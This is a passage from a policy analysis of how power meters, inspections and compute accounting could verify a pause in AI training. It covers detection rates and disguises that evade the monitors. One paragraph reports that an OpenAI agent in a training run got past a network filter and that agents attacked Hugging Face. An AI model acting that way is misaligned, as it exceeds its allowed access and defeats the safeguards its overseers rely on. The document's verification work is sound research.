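As a fallback, Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty requires an operator to power off a set of chips if the Technical Body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about them. In-person inspectors, or another mechanism the Technical Body has approved, must then continually verify that the chips stay off. The Technical Body does not have to show that anyone broke the rules. Scher and colleagues see an incentive in this, since a country may keep using its chips for as long as supervision can confirm that the use is safe.

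Some sites could stay off for a long time. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that chip owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring. Until something better exists, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. They think two to five years is the best available estimate for developing on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that cheats in secret but fears being caught. This is a problem for military and intelligence facilities, because the automated checks that the article offers them are not ready yet.

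The article doesn't mention using a power meter this way, though a meter is an obvious candidate for the "other" mechanism. Suppose meters on every supply to the example site show a total of 50 kW. That could run only about 50 H100s at full power, even if the building itself used nothing. At 40% of their top speed, 50 H100s would take 19 months to reach the draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the only kind of pause for which a meter at the edge of the site comes close to enforcing limits that strict.

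Fifty chips are still more than the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, and they could exceed its reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in six days. The verifier can make the check stricter by having the operator put lighting and security on a separate circuit, so that the cables to the data halls should carry no power. But billing meters are unreliable near zero load. The international standard requires a class 0.2S meter to start registering at a thousandth of its rated current, which is 10 kW for a meter sized for 10 MW, and it sets no accuracy limit below 1% of the rated current. A voltage detector on the hall side of an open switch is cheaper and more conclusive, because nothing can draw power from a cable that has no voltage.

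A near-zero reading therefore proves that the metered supplies are feeding almost no computation. Inspectors have to establish the rest. They would need to:

- lock and seal the main switches open on both grid feeds, the generators and the large batteries;
- disconnect any batteries inside the racks;
- look for cables that do not appear on the declared plans;
- count the chips and seal the racks.

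Checking for heat works better at a switched-off data centre than at a working one, because an inspector with a thermal camera could find a single warm rack in a cold building.

The verifier also has to notice a restart quickly. Once the power is back, 10,000 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in about three days, so monthly visits to check a sealed switch would be far too infrequent. A detector that sends an alarm as soon as voltage returns would leave the verifier almost all of those three days to respond.

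### The precedent of the plutonium reactors

The United States and Russia have already monitored each other's switched-off equipment. In September 1997 they signed an agreement on the reactors that had made plutonium for their nuclear weapons. All 14 American reactors and 10 of the 13 Russian ones had shut down by then, and both governments promised not to restart them. According to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), American and Russian monitors would install seals or other monitoring equipment at the closed reactors and return periodically to inspect them, so that nobody could restart a reactor without detection. A joint commission would oversee the agreement and resolve any problems.

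The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, was responsible for the monitoring on the American side and worked with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*.

Monitoring the reactors was much like checking that a data centre is switched off, because monitors only had to establish whether a reactor could have run since their last visit, not how it was being used. Periodic visits were enough for reactors because they make plutonium slowly, but they would not be enough for data centres. Drafters could copy the seals and joint commission from the 1997 agreement, but they would have to add a live signal.

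A data centre that has to stay in service resembles three Russian plutonium-production reactors that were still running in 1997. Russia had agreed in June 1994 to shut them down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors*, but it never let that agreement take effect because the reactors also supplied heat and electricity to two Siberian cities that had no other source. The 1997 agreement therefore let them run, on condition that Russia converted them by 2000 so that they no longer made weapon-grade plutonium.

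Once the reactors were allowed to run, seals on a switch could not verify that. According to the fact sheet, American monitors would measure random samples of the fresh fuel going into the converted reactors. They would also install devices where used fuel came out, to make sure that operators removed it only on schedule.

The exception for essential services lasted longer than planned. The three reactors shut down between 2008 and 2010, according to *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) by NTI, a US nuclear security non-profit. In 1997 the two sides expected the reactors to produce between 4.5 and 9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium before conversion, but NTI puts the amount extracted from their fuel since then at 15 tonnes. This was not a violation, because Russia had promised not to use the new plutonium in weapons, but the agreement was meant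 to end production within about three years. Negotiators who exempt data centres because businesses or hospitals depend on them can expect similar pressure to extend the exemption.

### Chips powered but idle

An operator might prefer to leave its chips powered during a short pause, because restarting thousands of servers takes time and some of them fail. The verifier would then have to decide whether a site drawing a few megawatts is idle.

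The idle draw of the A100 in the study by Kimpson and colleagues varied by about 33 watts, depending on what the chip had been doing and whether a program was loaded. If the idle draw of each chip at the example site were equally uncertain, the total uncertainty would be

10,000 × 33 W = 0.33 MW

which is the full draw of about 330 H100-equivalents. At 40% of top speed, 330 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in about three months.

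This is only an illustration. It applies measurements of one older chip to 10,000 newer ones, and there are reasons to think the answer could be either too high or too low.

This figure may be too high because the top of the range, 96.2 watts, came from a chip that had just finished heavy work. Its draw fell to 76.5 watts over the next four measurements. No chip should be in that state a day into a pause. If Kimpson and colleagues had used the median reading for each idle state, the range would have been 23.9 watts, including an allowance for error in the chip's energy counter. They kept the peak because a meter cannot show which idle state a chip is in.

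This estimate may be too low because it assumes that every undeclared chip adds a full kilowatt. Part of that kilowatt is overhead that an idle site draws anyway, so each undeclared operation can add much less energy. For an A100 with no declared work, the hidden-compute bound is about 0.26. At this site, that equals the capacity of 2,600 chips, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in four or five days. If undeclared operations used at least as much energy as those of the language model the researchers measured, the bound would fall to about 0.05, or 520 chips, and reaching the threshold would take about three weeks.

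The rest of the site adds uncertainty too. If servers, network and cooling draw 3 MW while the chips are idle, and the verifier knows that figure only to within 10%, another 0.3 MW is unexplained.

Kimpson and colleagues explain that inspectors could not solve the problem by recording the power drawn by idle chips for a day, because the operator can change the idle state at any time. Measuring the range of idle power beforehand does not narrow it. Only a sensor that observes the idle state on site, or a rule about which idle states the operator may use, would do that. An agreement could, for instance, require that no program be loaded on any chip, the state in which the A100 drew the least power. Inspectors could then record a baseline, and the operator would have to explain any lasting rise above it.

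Meters at the racks would help too. A rack with 32 H100s would have an idle uncertainty of about 1.1 kW, based on the A100 figures, while a single eight-chip server going from idle to full load adds about 5 kW. A rack meter could therefore reveal one busy server, which would be too small to detect in the reading for the whole site. But this would require more than 600 meters so that chips nobody is allowed to use could stay on. For any pause longer than a few days, it would be simpler to leave a few racks powered for maintenance and switch the rest off.

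### No training, but services continue

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in the summer of 2026 while continuing to serve users. The companies were making decisions about their own models, not meeting commitments under an agreement, but their actions show what a limited pause looks like.

In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some *reinforcement learning*, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The two-week pause covered work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company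 halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter. It stopped that run and announced a pause in other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The August halts ended within weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

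Suppose a foreign verifier had owned a trusted meter at every data centre the two companies used. It could have confirmed very little.

A meter would have recorded a change only if the companies had left chips idle. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s draws 100 MW, and a training run on 10,000 of them stops. If those chips then sit idle, they and their share of the rest of the site draw 2 to 4 MW instead of 10, so the reading falls by 6 to 8 MW. A fall of that size is easy to measure, but a change in the number of users could also cause it. The companies also had good reasons to keep the chips busy, since idle chips cost almost as much to own and both companies had users to serve and other research to run. If they had moved the chips to that work, the reading might hardly have changed.

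OpenAI's largest run had not started, so holding it back could not reduce current power use. At best, the verifier could have reported that no large new load appeared before 28 August.

The companies also drew distinctions that have little to do with electricity. OpenAI separated its most capable models from the others, and inference with tools from inference without them. Anthropic separated higher-risk training environments from the rest. If its engineers replaced a risky set of practice tasks with a safe one, the chips could have kept doing almost the same calculations on the same model. Faster readings might help a verifier distinguish training from inference, but even a perfect method would not reveal whether a practice task was dangerous. To check such a halt, a verifier would need access to the companies' code and records of what they ran. An outsider with only a meter could not tell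 whether OpenAI had since resumed training.

The companies designed these halts to make their own systems safer, not to reassure a rival, so none of this counts against the halts. But it suggests that governments shouldn't copy those terms into a treaty and expect to enforce them with meters.

A treaty could instead define the pause in physical terms, most simply by making part of it a shutdown. The operator names the halls it used for training and cuts their power, and the verifier checks them like any switched-off site. The remaining halls can still serve users, but they could also train in secret. If half the chips at the example site stay on, they would take about six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than the three days the full site would need, so a partial shutdown does little to enforce a limit that low. They would take 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives inspectors and informants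 much more time to expose the training.

The draft treaty also lets the Technical Body restrict how working chips may operate. It could limit how fast the chips compute or access memory, or which number formats they use. It could also require slow connections between chips, which Scher and colleagues expect would rule out training, but not inference, with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors would then check cables, and the meter would matter less. Reinforcement learning may weaken this approach, because much of it is inference, in which the model runs to produce attempts. Both companies paused reinforcement learning in August.

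### If the work or the chips move elsewhere

A sceptic could still object that a pause at one site achieves nothing if the operator continues somewhere else. The objection is strongest for computing work, because it can be moved as data. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in half an hour. Continuing a paused training run elsewhere requires several times as much data, but transferring it still takes only hours.

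A pause has to cover every declared facility where the work could continue. If training stops at all of them, the operator gains nothing by moving a run from one metered site to another. If the pause covers only some sites, the verifier must also watch the others, and their meters would reveal the move only if the chips taking over the work had been idle. A pause that applies to a company is weaker than one that applies to buildings, because the company can rent chips in somebody else's data centre.

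Chips are harder to move. The 10,000 H100s at the example site sit in 1,250 servers of about 130 kg each, more than 160 tonnes in total, and would need 10 MW of power at any new site. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval for any transfer, and inspectors may watch. The Technical Body can also ask for custody records and require a state to gather its chips into fewer sites. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until somebody certifies their destruction, so an operator cannot explain missing chips by claiming it threw them away.

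The meter helps least with this check under the strictest pause, when the chips are switched off, because removing them does not change the reading. Inspectors then have to rely entirely on rack seals, cameras at the loading bays and repeated counts, as inspectors relied on seals at the closed reactors.

These rules apply only to chips that a state has declared, and Koopmanschap and Barten's search for gaps shows that many might not be declared. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres located only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A hundred thousand would fill ten sites the size of the example.

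## Checking for undeclared training at a site that stays in use

If a pause stops only training, the chips stay in use, and the verifier has to judge from the power record what they are doing. It can look for features that nearly all large training runs share, or it can compare the readings with recordings of work it has approved at that site. If an operator secretly mined cryptocurrency on chips it had declared for inference, a perfect test for training would not flag this, but a perfect comparison with the declared work would.

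The two questions also require different preparation. The verifier needs examples of training, including disguised training, to recognise it, while recognising declared work requires trustworthy recordings of permitted work.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a large training run, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how it would adjust the model's parameters. The chips then exchange and average these adjustments so all copies of the model stay identical. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. As *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains, the software that links the chips enforces this wait, so all the chips in a job switch at the same time between calculating and communicating.

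Chips draw less power while they communicate. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled the effect on electricity grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each step, and power falls by roughly 30% for the rest. If the chips at the 10 MW example site draw 7 MW while calculating, the site's load drops by about 2 MW and recovers roughly once a second. Large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of ways to smooth these swings.

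*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence from real hardware. It includes power records from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model together. Power dropped at regular intervals on all eight.

Inference has no shared clock of this kind. Servers add and remove users' requests continually, so the amount of work keeps changing. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) recorded power rising and falling repeatedly as chips read prompts and generated answers. It also recorded large, regular drops during fine-tuning, a smaller form of training, whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model.

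The rhythm of training varies. One overheating chip or congested cable slows every step until the problem clears, which can take hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency will therefore miss many training runs.

### Finding the rhythm with a site meter

The simulations that produced the minimum of two readings a second also tested a method for following a rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Kimpson and colleagues adapted it from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. The method, called a Viterbi tracker, cuts a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

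V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / N

Here N is the number of frames. L is the natural logarithm of the fluctuation at the chosen frequency divided by the median fluctuation in that frame. J is the number of places the chosen frequency moves along the list of 23 between one frame and the next. Training produces a strong fluctuation whose frequency changes slowly, so L is high and J is low. Inference can also produce strong fluctuations, but their frequency jumps between frames, and the penalty for these jumps cancels most of the gain from a high L.

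In the simulated data centre, one main job, either training or inference, made up 90% of the AI load, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute records raised an alarm when the main job was inference. The tracker detected every training run whose rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% of those whose rhythm wandered most. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm wandered moderately.

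A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute records, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive records. For each one they calculated p, the share of 5,000 simulated records without a main training run that scored at least as high, and converted it to

e = 1 / (2√p)

The method multiplied these values together over the day and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. If the site is not training, e averages 1, and the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever getting that high, provided the records are independent. A record with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5. The highest possible score multiplies it by about 35, so an obvious training run could trigger the alarm after two records, or ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the method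 raised three false alarms.

The researchers also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training, at 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute records. The most effective disguise, a variant they added later, hid 73% of records. By combining records, the researchers caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The example site would need about three days to reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, so most alarms would come in time for inspectors to act.

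The same test would probably miss nearly all of the remaining 13% of runs even if they lasted for months, because the product did not tend to grow for those runs. An operator who could identify such a run in advance could reliably avoid this detector.

With the disguise, a language model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings. An increase of that size would be a serious burden on a large run, but nobody has tested whether it also applies to models thousands of times bigger.

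### Recognising training on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp used the recordings from their probe on one H200 to train software that first separates AI from other work and then training from inference. They made 930 recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The software classified 97% of recordings correctly when its training data included none from the same model. However, the training data often included closely related models. For example, the recordings covered three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, so the software could be tested on one size after training on the other two.

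A single chip does not communicate with other chips, so communication creates no rhythm in its power draw. Training stood out mainly by the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step. Memory speed limits this update, so it draws less power than the calculations before it, and inference has no equivalent step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded training disguised in four ways. The table gives the share of training recordings that the software detected, as a range across models. The last column gives the share after they also trained the software on the other three disguises.

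| Recording | Software trained without disguises | Software trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Disguise D | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Adding a rule that checked for the power dip during the parameter update raised detection of disguise D to between 98% and 100%. But the researchers designed this rule after seeing how the disguise had evaded the software, and a verifier facing a new disguise would not have that advantage. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the researchers reported slowdowns.

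Faster readings probably helped. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) classified work using nine of the chip's own counters, read once a second. Accuracy was about 98% across nine types of Nvidia chip, but only 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect.

Software that learns to recognise training may also fail when applied to another operator's work. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's software from their published recordings and tested it on his own recordings. The version trained on recordings without disguises missed one hidden training run completely. The version trained on recordings with disguises detected that run, but also labelled every recording of permitted prompt reading as training. A verifier could not have predicted either mistake from the original results.

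### Comparing the readings with permitted work

Scher and Thiergart propose recording workloads while inspectors have access to the code. This approach avoids this problem because the recordings come from the operator's own chips and the verifier does not need to know what every kind of training looks like.

Kimpson tested the idea on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. He trained the software to recognise normal current using about an hour of this work. The software scored each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it was, and Kimpson used another half-hour of recordings to set the threshold above which a score counted as suspicious. The stretches started one second apart, and an alarm went off when three out of five in a row were suspicious.

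On the test day he inserted 192 episodes of undeclared training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, probably because the previous episode had just ended. The monitor detected the rest after a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Across all five disguises he tried, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, although it had not learned from any examples of training.

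The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated answers for only 28 minutes, without a false alarm, and a test that short is statistically consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 an hour if a verifier monitored 10,000 chips separately. The margin for detecting hidden training was also thin, since the least suspicious stretch scored 0.658 and a different choice of calibration recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641.

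An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to what nuclear inspectors call an anomaly, which obliges them to investigate but does not establish a violation. The monitor suits an agreement in which operators must declare all their work, but it would be a poor fit for one that bans training and lets operators do anything else undeclared.

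### When the reference recordings are wrong

The comparison depends completely on the reference recordings. Kimpson tested this by leaving out some of the declared work. The table separates the recordings used to train the software on what was normal from those used to set the threshold.

| Recordings used for learning | Recordings used for the threshold | Hidden episodes missed | Alarms on declared work |
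|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work | Answers and idle | 0 of 188 | One in 8.8 hours |
| Answers only | Answers only | None, but 164 began during an alarm | Almost constant while idle |
| Answers only | Answers and idle | 188 of 188 | None |

In the second row, the software had no data from idle chips, so it flagged them as suspicious. The monitor was useless, but inspectors would know within minutes that something was wrong.

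The third row shows a more dangerous failure. The software still scored idle time as highly unusual, but the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, so the threshold rose and hidden training fell below it. The monitor missed all of the hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so its output looked like that of a working monitor on a day with no hidden training. An honest clerical error could cause this failure.

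Training that gets into the reference recordings has a similar effect. The monitor missed the hardest hidden run entirely when training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, and it classified one common kind of training as normal when training made up 7% of the learning recordings. It raised no alarm on declared work in either case.

Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and know what the chips are running during them. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors read the code, and suggest using harmless data so that the operator does not have to reveal users' requests. They concede that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they read is the code on the chips. Nuclear disarmament specialists have a similar problem, since somebody must show that a reference warhead is real before other warheads can be compared with it.

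Recording the reference in a single visit is not enough. Kimpson made references from about four minutes of one recording session, and they flagged an average of 29% of the same declared work on other days. His full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 stretches of answer generation. New permitted work, such as a model that reads prompts differently, would need a new recording before it went into service.

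### Testing the monitor with known work

A monitor that fails to detect training can look exactly like a working one, so the verifier should test it with work that ought to raise an alarm. Inspectors could run a short training job on a monitored chip and check whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every stretch of such a job, while the monitor in the third row of the table flagged 0.17%, so one test would have exposed the fault.

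However, an easy test can give false confidence. When training had contaminated the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest hidden run. The test jobs should therefore include some whose power use closely resembles that of the permitted work. The verifier would need to develop these jobs and keep them secret from the operator until the test.

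An agreement that bans training would have to exempt the tests, but they use very little computation. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, roughly a seven-thousandth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

### Reinforcement learning

All three detection studies tested forms of training in which chips repeatedly calculate and apply adjustments to a model. In reinforcement learning, the chips make these adjustments only after the model has generated attempts at a task, and generating those attempts, which is inference, can take most of the time.

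*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) timed each stage of reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generation took 49% of the time on ordinary prompts and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took more than 95% of the time when the model could write answers of 32,000 tokens or more.

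If generating takes 95% of the time, an average five-minute record would contain 15 seconds of parameter updates, about the length of one of the tracker's frames. The score averages over 36 frames, so the tracker would probably miss the updates. The verifier could instead look for the slower alternation between generating and updating. These stages load the chips differently enough that *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate clock speed for each. However, a complete cycle can take minutes, so the verifier would need much longer records to recognise a pattern.

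Even that alternation may not occur. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that can generate attempts and update the model at the same time, so neither group of chips has to wait for the other. Developers have good commercial reasons to work this way. The site's total power would then combine a large load that looks like inference with a smaller one that looks like training.

Comparing readings with reference recordings might work better, provided the verifier had meters on the racks or chips that update the model. Readings from the chips that generate attempts could perfectly match those for declared inference, because the chips would be doing the same kind of work. Scher and Thiergart anticipate a broader version of this problem, in which developers use most of their computation to generate training data and very little to adjust the model. Verifying a pause that covers reinforcement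 learning would then depend much more on access to code and records than on power readings.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centres. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if the sites train in step, their power use rises and falls with the same timing. A verifier with a meter at every declared facility could look for sites whose power cycles speed up and slow down together. Two sites that did this for days would almost certainly be working on the same job.

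A run is harder to detect if it takes up only a small part of the load at each of several sites. If ten sites each provide 1,000 of the 10,000 chips a run needs, training uses a tenth of the chips at a site like the example. The power swing there would be about 200 kW instead of 2 MW, while the load from users' requests on the other 9,000 chips would still vary. Kimpson and colleagues detected simulated runs that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. They also detected every run when the main job's share fell to 20%, but the rest of that load came from smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. Neither test shows whether the tracker would find a run that makes up 10% of the load at a busy inference site. Metering individual halls or racks would make such a run a larger share of what each meter records.

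Sites do not always have to synchronise after each training step. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments with a model of 1.1 billion parameters in which groups of chips trained for 125 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in the model's quality. The chips within each group still have to wait for one another, so each site should keep a rhythm. But the rhythms at different sites could drift apart, and the verifier could then no longer link the sites by the similarity of their rhythms.

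### Other loads with a similar rhythm

Some permitted work draws power in patterns as regular as those of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. They gave the verifier three classification methods that were more elaborate and used several features of the power record. Each method wrongly classified at least 97% of every load's records as training.

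Hardware can cause regular oscillations by itself. On an A100, the researchers measured an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second caused by the chip's own power management. This particular effect should matter less at a large site. Controllers on separate chips are not synchronised, so their combined oscillation grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from a training run grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the oscillation is a hundred times smaller relative to the training swing than it is on one chip.

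A more precise meter would not solve the general problem, because no analysis of the power record can distinguish two loads that produce the same one. One of the simulated loads performed all the operations of training and then discarded the result, so no model improved, but its power record was the same as that of real training. Kimpson's H200 monitor likewise flagged a training job that discarded every update.

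The verifier could keep a list of known oscillations at each site, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. It could also include regular permitted loads in the reference recordings. That stops the false alarms, but it may cause the monitor to accept training that looks similar. If a load closely resembles training, it might be safer to move the work to a separate hall where inspectors can check the code.

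The same difficulty arises more directly when an agreement allows small fine-tuning jobs but bans large training runs. The tracker may correctly detect a training rhythm every day without showing whether anybody broke the rules. To estimate the size of a job, the verifier would have to go back to energy totals, which can be converted to operations only with wide uncertainty. The tracker is much more useful where a site has agreed to do no training at all.

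### From simulations and single chips to a real site

The results for a site meter still come only from simulation, though the simulated training is based on published measurements of step times and power swings. Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference load themselves and did not check it against measured records. If real inference is more regular than their version, the true false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. Ko and Zhu could not test their training model thoroughly because companies keep facility-scale power data private.

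The chip experiments used real hardware, but they can't fill this gap. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the repeating cycle of training steps changed the draw by only a few watts, because the chip never had to wait for others. The probes picked up much faster changes within each step. Power supplies would smooth out many of these before they reached a site meter, and thousands of chips doing different things would obscure the rest. So although a probe on one H200 detected training in three seconds, a verifier shouldn't expect a site meter to do the same.

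Kimpson's declared work was also unusually simple. He used one model with 168 million parameters on one chip, whereas a commercial site may serve many far larger models and update its software often. He did not test how many recordings such a site would need, or whether a reference built from such varied work would still exclude training.

These studies also tested only disguises that the researchers chose, and on the H200 Kimpson did not adjust his to defeat the monitor. A state with skilled engineers could keep trying until it found a better disguise, and the detection rate could then be lower than the 87% or 99.9% measured in these tests.

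Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace the simulation with measurements of many chips training together, but say they do not currently have the equipment. A company could make a useful start without any disguised training by recording a busy inference site's power use at least twice a second for several weeks and running the tracker on the readings. If the tracker often raised false alarms on ordinary work, researchers would have to improve it before its success at detecting disguised training mattered much.

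## Combining meter readings with chip accounting and inspections

Even with a perfect power record of the 10 MW example site, a verifier would not know how many chips are switched off, whether the declared work took place, or what the state is doing elsewhere. Other checks can supply some of this information. Baker and colleagues divided verification using nuclear inspectors' distinction between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the operator did the work it declared, and complete if nobody used the declared chips for undeclared work and the state has no large undeclared sites. Power meters mainly help to find undeclared work on declared chips. The table shows what the verifier could learn from each source.

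| Source | What the verifier learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical count | how many chips a site has, and so the most it could compute | what the chips did |
| Power meters | when the chips were busy, and a limit on their use | which work they did |
| Re-execution | whether declared work gives the declared results | any work left out of the declaration |
| Network records | what data entered and left the site | computation whose results stay inside |
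| Inspectors and informants | the reasons for a discrepancy | whatever people conceal |

Baker and colleagues estimate an agreement's chance of catching a violation from its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will look for that one. They also warn that two small violations, one at a declared site and one at an undeclared site, could add up to a large one. As a safety margin, each check could be designed to detect half the prohibited amount of computation.

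Some agreements can be verified using only part of the table. If the rule limits how many chips a state may own, the verifier can count the declared chips and look for undeclared ones without knowing how they are used. To check a limit on total operations, the verifier also needs evidence of what the chips did.

### Three ways to account for computation

*Compute accounting* compares the computation a site could have done, or did, with the part that verified declarations explain. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour, which cloud companies also use for billing. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. To do this, the verifier:

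1. multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period;
2. subtracts the hours in which chips were off or idle, according to the meters;
3. checks the operator's declarations of what the chips did;
4. works out how many chip-hours the verified work needed, and subtracts them;
5. compares the remainder with the smallest violation that matters.

Converting declared work into chip-hours is the hardest of these steps. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to match declared work with off-chip sensor readings. One of these ways uses operations instead of chip-hours.

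| Method | What the verifier measures | How much the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | chip-hours in use | declared FLOP ÷ (top speed per hour × highest plausible efficiency) |
| Operations | operations, estimated from power | declared FLOP × allowed ratio for repeated operations |
| Signature | chip-hours in use | chip-hours whose power or network pattern matches the verified work |

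In the efficiency method, efficiency means the share of a chip's top speed that goes into operations the job requires. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If the best plausible efficiency is 50%, a declared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The verifier assumes a high efficiency so that an operator cannot gain spare hours by running the chips more efficiently than expected.

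Because of this caution, an honest operator that trained at 40% efficiency would have used 6.9 million chip-hours and be unable to explain 1.4 million of them. Baker and colleagues suggest using an efficiency that operators achieve in practice, and helping slow operators to reach it. It would be unusual for arms control inspectors to help a rival train faster, but Baker and colleagues think the gains would be limited because developers commonly reach about 50% already.

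In the operations method, the verifier estimates the number of operations from the power record, although energy per operation varies widely. Even a perfect estimate could make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some operations to save memory. The unexplained 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. Repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third more operations, so an allowance for that would still leave 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained.

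Baker and colleagues suggest a limit on repetition, which would settle the allowance in advance. A ban on all repetition would be the easiest to check but would make training much less efficient. Inference is simpler because chips don't normally repeat operations during it. The efficiency method largely avoids the problem because it counts hours of use. A verifier should not apply the strictest version of both methods to training, because the fastest way to train usually involves some repetition.

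The signature method applies the comparison with reference recordings to the whole account instead of single stretches of work. Its main uncertainty is whether an operator could produce the expected power pattern with fewer chip-hours and use the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for further research. They also suggest combining signatures with the efficiency method, because a new algorithm that lets an operator work faster than the verifier assumed might also change the power pattern.

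The efficiency method seems the most practical of the three to start with. Electricity meters on the supply to each server or rack can count busy hours, and operators already keep similar records for their customers.

### Checking the declarations

In all three methods, the verifier subtracts only work it has verified. To verify a training run, it can use the copies of the model that developers save at regular intervals. It picks random pairs of consecutive copies, repeats the training between them with the declared code and data, and compares its result with the later copy. To verify inference, it reruns a random sample of users' requests.

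If a fraction p of the record is false and the verifier tests k random parts of it, the chance of finding at least one false part is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 1,000 stretches between saved copies, and 10% of them never took place. The declaration then overstates the work by 10²⁴ FLOP, which means the chips were free to do that much other work. A verifier who reruns 30 stretches has a 96% chance of finding a false one. The reruns take 3% of the original computation, or about a month on 256 H100s. If only 1% were false, the chance would be 26%.

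Repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same results, because computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues think engineers can make inference exactly repeatable, for instance by using whole numbers. For training, they cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

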